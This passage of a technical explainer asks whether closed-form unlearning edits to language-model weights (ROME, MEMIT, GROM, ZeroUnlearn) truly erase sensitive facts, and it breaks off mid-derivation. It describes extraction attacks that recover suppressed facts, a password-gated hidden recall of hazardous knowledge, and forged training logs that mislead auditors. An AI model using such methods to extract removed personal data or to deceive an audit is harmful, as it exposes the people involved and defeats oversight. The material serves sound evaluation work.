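# Do closed-form unlearning updates completely remove sensitive information from neural network weights?

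## How a network stores information and how a formula can edit it

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it stops using some of what it learned from its training data. The usual motives are privacy, copyright and safety. Language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them. In 2021 the chatbot Iruda became the subject of a lawsuit after generating real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the case as motivation. Deleting the personal data from the training set does not settle such a complaint, because the model that learned from it still exists.

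Retraining the model without the record would remove the record's influence, but for a large language model this is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model, usually by training it further. A smaller group uses closed-form updates, which calculate the change to the model's weights directly from a formula, usually by solving a linear system, without iterative training. Some proponents of these updates say that they remove the information completely. Whether that is right depends on where a network stores a fact and what the formula changes there.

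### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. They are arranged in matrices, and the network multiplies its vectors by these matrices one after another. The intermediate vectors, called hidden states, exist only while the model processes a particular input. Unlearning edits the weights, but much of the evidence on whether it worked comes from the hidden states.

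The networks at issue here are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an older model that appears in much of this research, has 48 of them. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token position to another. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there:

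h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the attention output, and m(l) is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this running sum its common name, the residual stream. The final hidden state is the original embedding plus the outputs of every attention and MLP layer. Editing one MLP matrix directly changes a single term of that sum. Later terms may also change, because later layers take the altered stream as input, but the terms added by earlier layers stay the same. Elhage and colleagues write that information written to a set of directions in the stream persists unless another layer deletes it.

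### The MLP as a memory

An MLP does its work in two steps. It first rescales its input, multiplies it by one matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function:

k = σ(W_up Norm(h(l−1) + a(l)))

It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection W, which gives the layer output m = Wk. The vector k is the key. (Attention layers have "keys" of their own, which are unrelated.)

The names come from an old idea in which a matrix serves as an associative memory, a store that returns a particular output for a particular key. Take two keys, k₁ and k₂, each of length one and at right angles to each other, and two outputs to go with them, v₁ and v₂. Set

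W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁ exactly, because k₁ᵀk₁ = 1 and k₂ᵀk₁ = 0. Both memories are spread over the same entries of the matrix. If the keys are not quite at right angles, say k₂ᵀk₁ = 0.2, the same multiplication gives v₁ + 0.2v₂, so a little of the second memory leaks into the first. A matrix that holds more keys than it has input dimensions cannot avoid such leakage. The best W is then the one that minimizes the total squared error between the outputs and their targets.

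*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the MLP layers in real language models have almost the same mathematical form as an earlier design called a key-value memory. It conjectured that each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) considered the whole matrix W instead of single neurons, and hypothesised that W acts as a linear associative memory for facts.

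Their evidence came from running each prompt three times. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The third kept the noise but restored selected internal vectors to their values from the first run. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. So the MLPs matter a good deal at that position, though restoring their outputs recovered at most about a third of the lost probability.

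Later editing work has mostly built on this picture, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the accumulated studies as strong evidence that models store facts in MLPs, though probably not only there. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on several model families and found the same pattern in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. The associative memory is best treated as a model of storage that fits some facts in some networks. It is convenient because it lets researchers treat making a network forget something as a linear algebra problem.

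### One fact, from prompt to answer

A competent model continues the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the city of" with "Warsaw". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their account of how a model gets from prompt to answer is roughly as follows.

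In the early layers, attention brings the parts of the name together at its last token, "Curie". The MLPs at that position form keys from the combined vector and add the corresponding outputs to the residual stream. These outputs carry many things about the person, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For Curie, one would expect physics, radium, Poland and perhaps Warsaw. When Geva and colleagues translated such a vector for the American football player Joe Montana into words, the top results included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Across their prompts, close to half of the fifty highest-ranked tokens related to the subject. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes a similar but idealised case for the name Michael Jordan, in which MLPs first combine features and then retrieve associated facts, such as his playing basketball.

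Attention also carries the relation, expressed by "was born in the city of", to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. In the upper layers, attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and write it to the last position, making "Warsaw" the most likely next token. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name, in a band of middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%.

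Two details make it harder to edit the fact out. The researchers saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so a sizeable share of answers were produced some other way. They also found that the attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. An edit that stops an MLP from producing anything like "Warsaw" at the token "Curie" may well change the model's answer while leaving those heads untouched.

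### What to forget, what to keep and what to compare with

An unlearning request divides the training data D into two parts. The forget set D_f contains the examples or facts whose information should be removed. The retained data D_r are all the other examples, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The usual standard of comparison is a retrained model, produced by running the original training procedure from scratch on D_r alone. This notation comes from *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

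These definitions fit a database of customer records better than a language model. Thousands of web pages may mention Marie Curie's birthplace, and Xu and colleagues note that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the information stored in the model. Much of the editing literature avoids this problem by defining the forget set as a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), but this leaves it unclear which documents to exclude when retraining a model.

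Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also observe, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, that limits on storage, privacy and access often make the complete set of retained data unavailable. They instead use a mix of general text and text close in topic to the forget set. A formula that protects "the retained data" usually protects a sample of this kind.

### Repeated training and a single solution

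Iterative unlearning makes many small weight changes. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues applied to language models. Each step raises the training loss on the text to be forgotten, whereas ordinary training would lower it. The outcome depends on the step size and on when the operator stops.

A closed-form update starts from a statement of what the edited matrix should do and solves for the change that does it. Suppose the key k at "Curie" currently produces the output Wk, and the editor wants a neutral output v instead. Among all changes Δ that achieve this, the smallest is

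Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W + Δ by k gives exactly v, so the edit takes a single step and there is no stopping point to choose. For any other key q, the edit shifts the output by (v − Wk) times kᵀq / kᵀk, which is zero only if q is at right angles to k. If the key for "Pierre Curie" points in a similar direction to k, the output for that key changes too.

Such exact statements are possible because W is the last matrix in the MLP. Its output goes straight into the residual stream, so adding Δ to W shifts the stream at that point by Δk. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) explains that editing a matrix whose output still has to pass through a nonlinear function gives no such control.

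The weight change is closed-form, but the whole procedure may not be, because the target v must be chosen before the formula can be applied. Meng and colleagues search for it by numerical optimisation, and Wang and colleagues by gradient descent. Batorski and colleagues fix their target in advance and need only ordinary forward runs of the model, so the edit takes seconds.

The updates fall into three families, which differ in what they ask of the solution.

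- Least-squares updates look for the Δ that best satisfies several demands at once: new outputs for the forget keys, unchanged outputs for the retained keys and, in many versions, a small overall change, which a ridge penalty enforces. GROM is a recent example.
- Projection updates use a matrix that deletes chosen directions from a vector. Wang and colleagues confine the change to directions that the retained data hardly use. ZeroUnlearn, the method of Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, instead strips from the layer's output the directions that the original, unwanted outputs occupied.
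- Newton-step updates start from the training loss and pay no attention to the outputs of a particular layer. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, replace the trained weights w* with w* + H⁻¹g, where g is the removed example's contribution to the slope of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. The aim is to land where retraining would have landed. They developed the method for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than language models.

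### The claim of complete removal

The boldest recent claim for a closed-form update comes from the ZeroUnlearn paper, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Lin and colleagues took 50 facts at a time from Multi-CounterFact, a standard dataset, and applied their formula to the language model Llama-3.1. They then measured a forget score, the average probability that the edited model still assigned to the original answer when given the original query. The score fell to 0%, compared with 24.40% for an older editing method that had barely changed the model. Lin and colleagues describe the result as "complete removal of the sensitive information". Batorski and colleagues similarly write that their update removes content from the weights "instead of masking it".

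On a second collection of facts, ZsRE, the same method left Llama-3.1 with a forget score of about 33%, so only the Multi-CounterFact result supports the claim. Even there, the score measures only the last step from "Curie" to "Warsaw", the probability of one answer to one wording of the question. It does not measure what the hidden states contain before that answer, or what the unedited weights could still supply.

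## What complete removal would require

A forget score of 0% leaves other ways to look for the answer. Someone could reword the question, read the model's hidden states, or take the weights and train them further. "Complete removal" can mean at least four things, and a model may achieve one of them without the others:

- The output standard: the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary or reworded prompts.
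- The retraining standard: the updated model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model.
- The hidden-state standard: no decoder can read the information from any hidden state.
- The recovery standard: nobody who holds the weights can recover the information by any feasible procedure.

### How many guesses an attacker gets

A model that never gives "Warsaw" as its first answer may still give it as its third. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, therefore count a fact as deleted only if it stays out of a list of B candidate answers. Take N facts, and let Cᵢ be the list of B candidates that an attacker obtains for question i, whose true answer is yᵢ. Then

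AttackSuccess@B = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the list contains the answer and 0 if it does not.

"Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?" describes three situations in which leaking a short list of candidates that includes the right answer is as bad as leaking the answer alone. An attacker may be able to check guesses, as with a limited number of password attempts. An attacker may act on all the candidates at once, for instance by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. Or the person whose information it is may object, because she has little reason to think her phone number was deleted if an extraction method reliably puts it among ten candidates.

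The number of guesses allowed, B, has to suit the question. A list of twelve months always contains the right birth month, regardless of what information remains in the weights. Twenty different blind guesses at a year, from a plausible range of a hundred, will include the right one 20% of the time. A success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for blind guessing.

An attacker with black-box access can get candidates only by sending prompts and collecting answers, so the formula measures the output standard. With white-box access, the attacker can also use the weights and hidden states to find candidates, and the same formula then bears on the hidden-state and recovery standards. Patil and colleagues recovered facts from edited models with both kinds of access.

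### The retrained model as a control

A model can get a fact right without having seen it. Suppose a developer deletes every page that gives Marie Curie's birthplace and retrains. The remaining pages may still describe a Polish physicist whose family lived in Warsaw, and a competent model could infer that she was born there. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post about hazardous knowledge, raises the same problem with filtering training data in advance, since a large model may still be able to guess the facts that were removed.

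A correct answer from an edited model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the sensitive information remains. Stronger evidence comes from comparing how often the edited model and a model retrained without the data produce such answers. If attackers found 30% of the answers in the edited model and 28% in the retrained one, the edit would have done nearly everything that deleting the data could do. If they found only 3% in the retrained model, the edit would have removed much less than deleting the data could.

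It also follows that a model can meet the retraining standard and fail the output standard. Someone who objects to a company's use of her records might accept that result, but someone who wants a model to be unable to explain how to make a pathogen would not.

The usual formal version of the retraining standard is the definition of certified removal. Let U be the updated model and R a retrained model. Both are random, because training and some updates involve random choices. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires

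Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same distribution of models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no probability can differ between them by more than a factor of about 1.105. δ is a small allowance for cases where that bound fails. T can stand for any property of a model, such as giving "Warsaw" a probability above 1%, so the limits apply to every test someone might run on the resulting model.

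Having nearly the same weights as a model retrained without the sensitive data is not enough for complete removal. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which each training example has its own input feature. The weight on that feature is non-zero if the example is in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. An update that shrinks the weight to 0.001 makes the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can still tell that the example was in the training data.

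The inequalities apply in both directions, so an update can also violate them by suppressing an answer too thoroughly. If 1% of retrained models give "Warsaw" a probability below one in a million, and an edit always pushes it below that level, the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0.01e^ε + δ. When δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. An attacker could exploit this by asking the model to rank Polish cities as Curie's birthplace. Kraków and Łódź would get ordinary probabilities, but Warsaw would come last, behind towns that nobody would guess. The 0% forget score that Lin and colleagues reported for ZeroUnlearn is therefore no evidence that the retraining standard holds, and may even count against it, since a retrained model would probably give the true answer some probability.

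In a cruder case from the discussion below the blog post, an editor replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover the facts by reversing the answers.

A certificate with non-zero ε and δ allows some difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to forgotten images and looked for versions that an unlearned classifier still recognised and a retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, they found such traces for more than 7% of the forget set. They also prove that some disagreement is inevitable even under certified removal. The proof gives limited cause for concern, because for a given ε the probability it guarantees is proportional to δ, and it assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.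 The measurements are a better reason than the proof to test altered versions of the forgotten examples as well as the originals.

### What a decoder could read

The formal version of the hidden-state standard uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a secret S and a hidden state h,

I(S; h) = H(S) − H(S | h)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and H(S | h) is what remains once someone has seen h. If S is one of eight equally likely cities, H(S) is 3 bits. A hidden state that narrows the choice to two cities leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 2 bits. When it is zero, no decoder, however elaborate, can use h to improve on guessing.

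Taken literally, this condition is too strict. The hidden state has to represent the prompt, so a decoder that already knows where Curie was born can supply the answer just by recognising her name. Even an untrained network could therefore fail. In a fairer version, researchers assign a made-up person a random birthday before training, keep the prompt fixed, and require that the hidden states do not depend on which birthday the training text contained. In practice, they can approximate this by training a probe on some facts and testing it on unrelated ones.

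*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can fully meet the output standard while completely failing the hidden-state standard. At the end of a language model, a matrix W_out turns the hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose that for some direction d, W_out d has the same value for every token. Moving the hidden state along d then changes all the scores equally, without changing the probabilities. A network could therefore put the hidden state at +1 along d for one secret and at −1 for another. The outputs would be identical, but a decoder that read the hidden state along d could tell the two secrets apart.

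Their theorem also covers directions that are only nearly invisible. If the entries of W_out d differ from some common value by at most η, the information about the secret in the next token is at most

η² Var(μ)

where μ is the average position along d for each secret. The information in the hidden state is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along d. Only the first bound contains η, so output leakage can fall to zero while the second bound stays as large as one likes. The result assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the secret and the prompt. It establishes that such a model is possible, and whether edited models resemble it is a matter for probing experiments, which Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran.

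### What the weights could still supply

The weights may hold information that no input retrieves. Suppose an editor of a model with the two-item memory W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ changes an earlier matrix so that no prompt ever produces the key k₁. If v₁ is stored nowhere else, it will not appear in any hidden state, so the model meets the hidden-state standard. But W is unchanged, and anyone who works out k₁ can multiply W by it to obtain v₁, so the model fails the recovery standard.

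*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* treats removal from the weights as a stronger property than resistance to probes or to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions), because new jailbreaks can extract what old ones missed. The discussion under the post also considers a model that recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. An outsider with the weights might never find the password, but the developer who chose it could recover all the facts. Complete removal therefore requires that nobody, including the developer, can recover the information.

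"Feasible" is harder to define, and the recovery standard has no accepted formula. One could define the standard as the highest AttackSuccess@B that any attack achieves within a given budget, minus the same attack's score on a retrained model. Nobody can try every attack, so experiments can only establish a lower bound on that maximum.

A developer could meet the recovery standard by overwriting every weight with random numbers. No attacker could extract anything from the resulting model, but it would be useless and nothing like a retrained model. Recovery tests therefore need to be paired with a measure of damage, such as the change in the model's accuracy on other facts, which Patil and colleagues report.

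### Why the weights alone cannot prove it

Suppose training consisted of taking an average. The numbers 1 and 3 give 2, and so do 2 and 2. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether the 3 was in the data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that neural networks have the same problem. Each step of ordinary training moves the weights according to the average gradient (the slope of the loss) over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. A developer might try to prove retraining with a log of every batch and every intermediate model. A verifier would recompute the steps and accept small discrepancies, because rounding varies between machines. A dishonest developer could therefore take the original log and replace each batch that contains the record with another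 that produces nearly the same step. The weights would stay the same, but the new log would show a training run that never used the record.

They call this forging, and tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their program sampled random batches and kept the one that best matched the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the discrepancy was around one millionth. They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm. The algorithm must be able to remove the data's effect, and the developer must show that it ran the algorithm correctly.

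Later work has made the forged log look less threatening. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much recomputed training steps differ through rounding alone. Existing forging attacks often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, which an informed verifier would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a randomly drawn example is vanishingly unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone engineers the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove it performed a computation without revealing the private data involved, and includes defences against two known forging methods.

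All three help a verifier who has evidence about the procedure, but none lets anyone determine the training history from the final weights alone, so Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds. That point fits the retraining standard well, because ε and δ describe what a procedure produces over many runs, not a single set of weights.

Closed-form updates have the advantage that a verifier can recompute the change from the original weights, the keys and the target outputs, then compare it with the change the developer made. A match confirms that the developer applied the formula, but not that the formula removes the information.

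### The legal test

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of EU privacy law, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The answer matters because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

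The part about queries resembles the output standard, and the part about extraction resembles the recovery standard. The opinion states that an evaluation of anonymity should consider direct access to the model, so answers that reveal no personal data would not be enough to show that a model is anonymous. The opinion does not require zero mutual information or equivalence to a retrained model. A retrained model would not automatically qualify as anonymous either, because the opinion includes personal data that a model has inferred statistically, accurately or not, in what can be extracted.

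What counts as reasonable depends on circumstances such as the cost, the time needed and the available technology. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and one that only a company's employees can use. The same edited weights could therefore pass the test inside a company and fail it once the company publishes them. The test also applies to the whole model, so removing one person's data perfectly would not make the model anonymous if it still leaked somebody else's.

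### What each kind of test can establish

The EDPB also warns that if a model withstands known attacks in testing, that is evidence only that it resists those attacks. Most tests of unlearning have this limitation, and they differ in which standard of removal they can show a method fails to meet.

| Test | Standard | What a bad result establishes | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
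| Original and reworded prompts | Output | The model still gives the answer | These wordings did not bring it out |
| Membership audit over repeated runs | Retraining | ε exceeds a calculated value | This audit found no violation |
| Mathematical certificate | Retraining | (A failed proof settles nothing) | ε and δ are small, if the assumptions hold |
| Probe on hidden states | Hidden-state | A decoder can read the information, if it does worse on a retrained model | This probe could not read it at these layers |
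| White-box attack or fine-tuning | Recovery | The weights still supply the information, if the same attack does worse on a retrained model | These attacks did not recover it |
| Recomputing the update | None directly | The developer did something else | The developer applied the stated formula |

The membership audit comes from *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026). The auditor randomly chooses which batches of data to include in training and which to leave out, trains a model, and has the algorithm unlearn the included batches. The auditor then guesses from the resulting model which batches it was trained on. If unlearning were perfect, these guesses would be no better than chance. The more often they are right over repeated runs, the higher the lower bound on ε.

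The audit tested one Newton-type update on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. When the forget set was a random sample, the audit found with 95% confidence that ε was above 142.5. The factor e^ε then has at least 62 digits, which is too large to guarantee anything. The update has been proven to achieve certified removal only for convex losses (those with a single valley), and the network's loss was not convex.

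A low reading is much harder to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a method whose proof does apply to such networks, and loosened its target, in some runs to ε = 100,000. The audit still returned a bound of about zero. The method may remove far more than its proof guarantees, or the auditor's guesses may be too weak to detect what remains. The audit also requires dozens of training runs, which makes it impractical for large language models.

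Probes take less compute and have a similar asymmetry. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trains probes to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. It divides the information in the original model's hidden states into a part that the update removed and a part that the original and updated models share, which it calls residual knowledge. Its estimate of the shared part is a lower bound, so a high value is evidence that information remains, while a value near zero may only mean that the probe was too simple. However, a high value may overstate what remains, because the definition compares the updated model with the original, not with a retrained one. A model retrained without the forget set might still distinguish it from other text because the two are about different things.

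## Least-squares updates and what their algebra guarantees

These formulas began as a way to insert facts. Researchers wanted to correct outdated answers without retraining the model, and found that they could write the correction as a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Later methods adapted the formulas for deletion, mostly by changing the output that the matrix is meant to produce. They therefore share much of their algebra, and many of its limits, with two older methods, ROME and MEMIT.

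### One fact: ROME

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their hypothesis that the down-projection W works as an associative memory. The editor supplies a key k for the subject and an output v that would make the model give the new answer. ROME then changes W so that Wk equals v, using the change that least disturbs what the matrix already stores rather than the smallest one.

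Let the columns of K be the stored keys, let C = KKᵀ, and write ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, state the problem as

minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v

With r = v − Wk, the constraint becomes Δk = r. A Lagrange multiplier vector λ gives ΔC = λkᵀ, so Δ = λkᵀC⁻¹, and the constraint then fixes λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The result is

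Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

To see what C⁻¹ does, suppose C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the stored keys use the first coordinate far more than the second, and let k = (1, 1). The smallest possible change would shift the output for a typical stored key such as (1, 0) by half of r. ROME shifts it by about 1% of r, because it makes nearly all of the change through the little-used second coordinate.

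The constraint holds exactly for only one vector, k, which Meng and colleagues compute by averaging the keys from about fifty short random texts that end in the subject's name. In a real sentence the key will differ from that average, so the output will only be close to v. C is also an estimate, from a sample of Wikipedia text. These approximations did little harm in their test on ZsRE, where the edited GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer to 99.8% of the questions.

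### Many facts: MEMIT

Using ROME to edit one fact after another damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, tried this with 10,000 ZsRE facts on GPT-J. Afterward, the model gave 21.0% of the requested answers, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%. Their method, MEMIT, inserts all the facts together.

Its derivation starts from an assumption about pretraining, namely that it left W at the least-squares optimum for the stored keys K and their intended outputs M. Such an optimum satisfies

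WKKᵀ = MKᵀ

Now add a batch of new keys K_e with target outputs V_e. The new optimum W + Δ must satisfy

(W + Δ)(KKᵀ + K_eK_eᵀ) = MKᵀ + V_eK_eᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates M, which nobody knows, and leaves

Δ = (V_e − WK_e)K_eᵀ(C + K_eK_eᵀ)⁻¹

The editor needs only C, again estimated from sample text, multiplied by a weight (typically 15,000) that sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones. Gupta and colleagues derive the same formula without assuming anything about pretraining, by requiring the outputs for the old keys to stay close to their current values.

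MEMIT's new outputs only have to be close to their targets, whereas ROME's match exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the usual reason for this, that thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model. Gupta and colleagues solved the exact version for batches anyway and edited up to 10,000 facts at once, with results much like MEMIT's. But their formula inverts a matrix that was often close to singular, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal, and as a result their outputs don't match the targets exactly either. Exact matches are also generally impossible for batches of more than 6,400 keys in GPT-2 XL, because each key has 6,400 components and a larger batch cannot be linearly independent.

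MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It sets a target hidden state at layer 8, and each layer closes part of the remaining gap: a sixth at layer 3, a fifth of what is left at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. The keys must be recomputed after every step because each edit changes the input to the next layer. Each update is therefore a least-squares optimum only for its own layer's problem, and the algebra does not guarantee that the sequence is optimal for the whole network. In practice the method worked well, producing 96.7% of the 10,000 requested answers with 26.6% accuracy on unrelated facts.

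### From inserting to deleting

Either formula becomes a deletion method when the target contains no answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used refusals such as "I don't know" as targets. Applying ROME to 40 facts in Llama-2-7B reduced the overlap between the model's words and the correct answers to 0.01 on the forget set, but also to 0.04 on the retained data, so the model had become useless. Joining several questions into one and editing in a single refusal for all of them made ROME and MEMIT work much better.

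*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes both methods as suppressing behaviour rather than removing information, because they edit the place where a fact is most prominent and leave other places unchanged. The algebra is consistent with this, since the formulas treat "I don't know" as one more association to store.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, wanted to avoid storing anything new. Their ideal was to refit the matrix to the stored keys after leaving out K_w, the keys of the facts to be deleted. They point out that this has a closed-form solution, but that it depends on the outputs pretraining was aiming for, which are unavailable. The subtraction that produced MEMIT's formula shows what the solution would look like:

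Δ = −(V_w − WK_w)K_wᵀ(C − K_wK_wᵀ)⁻¹

Here V_w are the intended outputs for the facts to be deleted, so V_w − WK_w is the matrix's current error on those facts. If that error is zero, so is Δ. Leaving a memory out of a least-squares fit does not remove it from the matrix, because a matrix that fits all the memories exactly also fits the remaining ones exactly.

Wang and colleagues approximate V_w by WK_w, and under that approximation the ideal formula would change nothing. They instead maximize ‖ΔK_w‖² while limiting ‖ΔK‖², so that the edit disturbs the outputs for the unwanted facts as much as it can within a fixed limit on overall disturbance. They search for the solution iteratively, starting from a MEMIT edit that maps each fact to an end-of-text marker. When the search started from random numbers instead, under the same limit, GPT-2 XL still answered 88% of the ZsRE facts it had known,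 compared with 0.08% when the search started from MEMIT.

Knowledge Washing is an iterative method built on a closed-form one. In its standard setting, it left GPT-2 XL with 0.5% of its known ZsRE facts, compared with 4.6% for MEMIT alone. On a larger set of 26,896 known Wikipedia facts, 19.3% remained after Knowledge Washing and 29.7% after MEMIT. The objective rewards any disturbance and does not specify a replacement answer. For example, when prompted for the citizenship of the Norwegian chess player Magnus Carlsen, the washed model continued with "Denmark".

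### GROM's objective and its solution

GROM, published in August 2026, goes back to a closed form. It does not need a list of subjects, relations and objects. Batorski and colleagues run the model over the forget set and collect a key at every token position whose next token the model should stop predicting. These s keys become the columns of a matrix X_f, and r keys from the retained data become the columns of X_r. A matrix D, with one column per forget key, specifies how far each output should move and in which direction. The update P then minimises

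L(P) = (w_r/r)‖PX_r‖² + (w_f/s)‖PX_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖²

PX_r is the shift in the retained outputs, so the first term penalises any change in them. The second term penalises the gap between the actual shift in the forget outputs and the requested shift D. The last term is the ridge penalty. Dividing by r and s turns the sums into averages, and the positive weights w_r, w_f and μ set the relative importance of the three terms.

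To solve the problem, write each squared norm as a trace, ‖M‖² = tr(MMᵀ), and collect the terms that are quadratic in P:

L(P) = tr(PAPᵀ) − (2w_f/s) tr(PX_fDᵀ) + (w_f/s)‖D‖²

A = (w_r/r)X_rX_rᵀ + (w_f/s)X_fX_fᵀ + μI

The last term of L does not depend on P. Setting the derivative of the others to zero gives

2PA − (2w_f/s)DX_fᵀ = 0

and multiplying by the inverse of A gives the update:

P = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹

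The inverse of A always exists because, for any non-zero vector x, xᵀAx is the sum of μ‖x‖², which is positive, and two terms that cannot be negative. The solution P is also unique, because moving from P to P + H raises the loss by tr(HAHᵀ), which is positive unless H is zero. Apart from the ridge penalty and the weights, the solution has the same form as MEMIT's, with D in place of V_e − WK_e.

### A case small enough to do by hand

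Take one forget key, (1, 0), and one retained key, (0, 1). Set both weights to 1 and the ridge penalty to 0.1. Let the matrix's old output for the forget key be v_f, and request its complete cancellation by setting D = −v_f. Then

A = (1.1, 0; 0, 1.1)

where the semicolon separates the rows, and

P = −v_f (1, 0) / 1.1

The update cancels 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the old output and leaves 9%. The retained output does not change because the dot product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero.

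The shortfall comes from the ridge penalty. If the requested shift is D, the forget keys receive DG, where G = (w_f/s)X_fᵀA⁻¹X_f. Whenever μ is positive, all the eigenvalues of G are below one, so the total shift is always smaller than the one requested. An editor can compensate by requesting a larger shift. In the example, setting D = −1.1v_f makes the forget output exactly zero.

Without that correction, the remaining 9% still points in the same direction as v_f, so anyone who can read the output can recover the original vector by multiplying it by 11. Greatly shrinking an output can change the model's answer, because the output becomes small relative to everything else in the residual stream, but it removes none of the information in the output.

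### The two targets

Both of GROM's targets add something to the old output instead of cancelling it.

Token suppression is for tests of what the model writes. At each forget position it pushes the output away from the token that came next in the text:

d = −βαu

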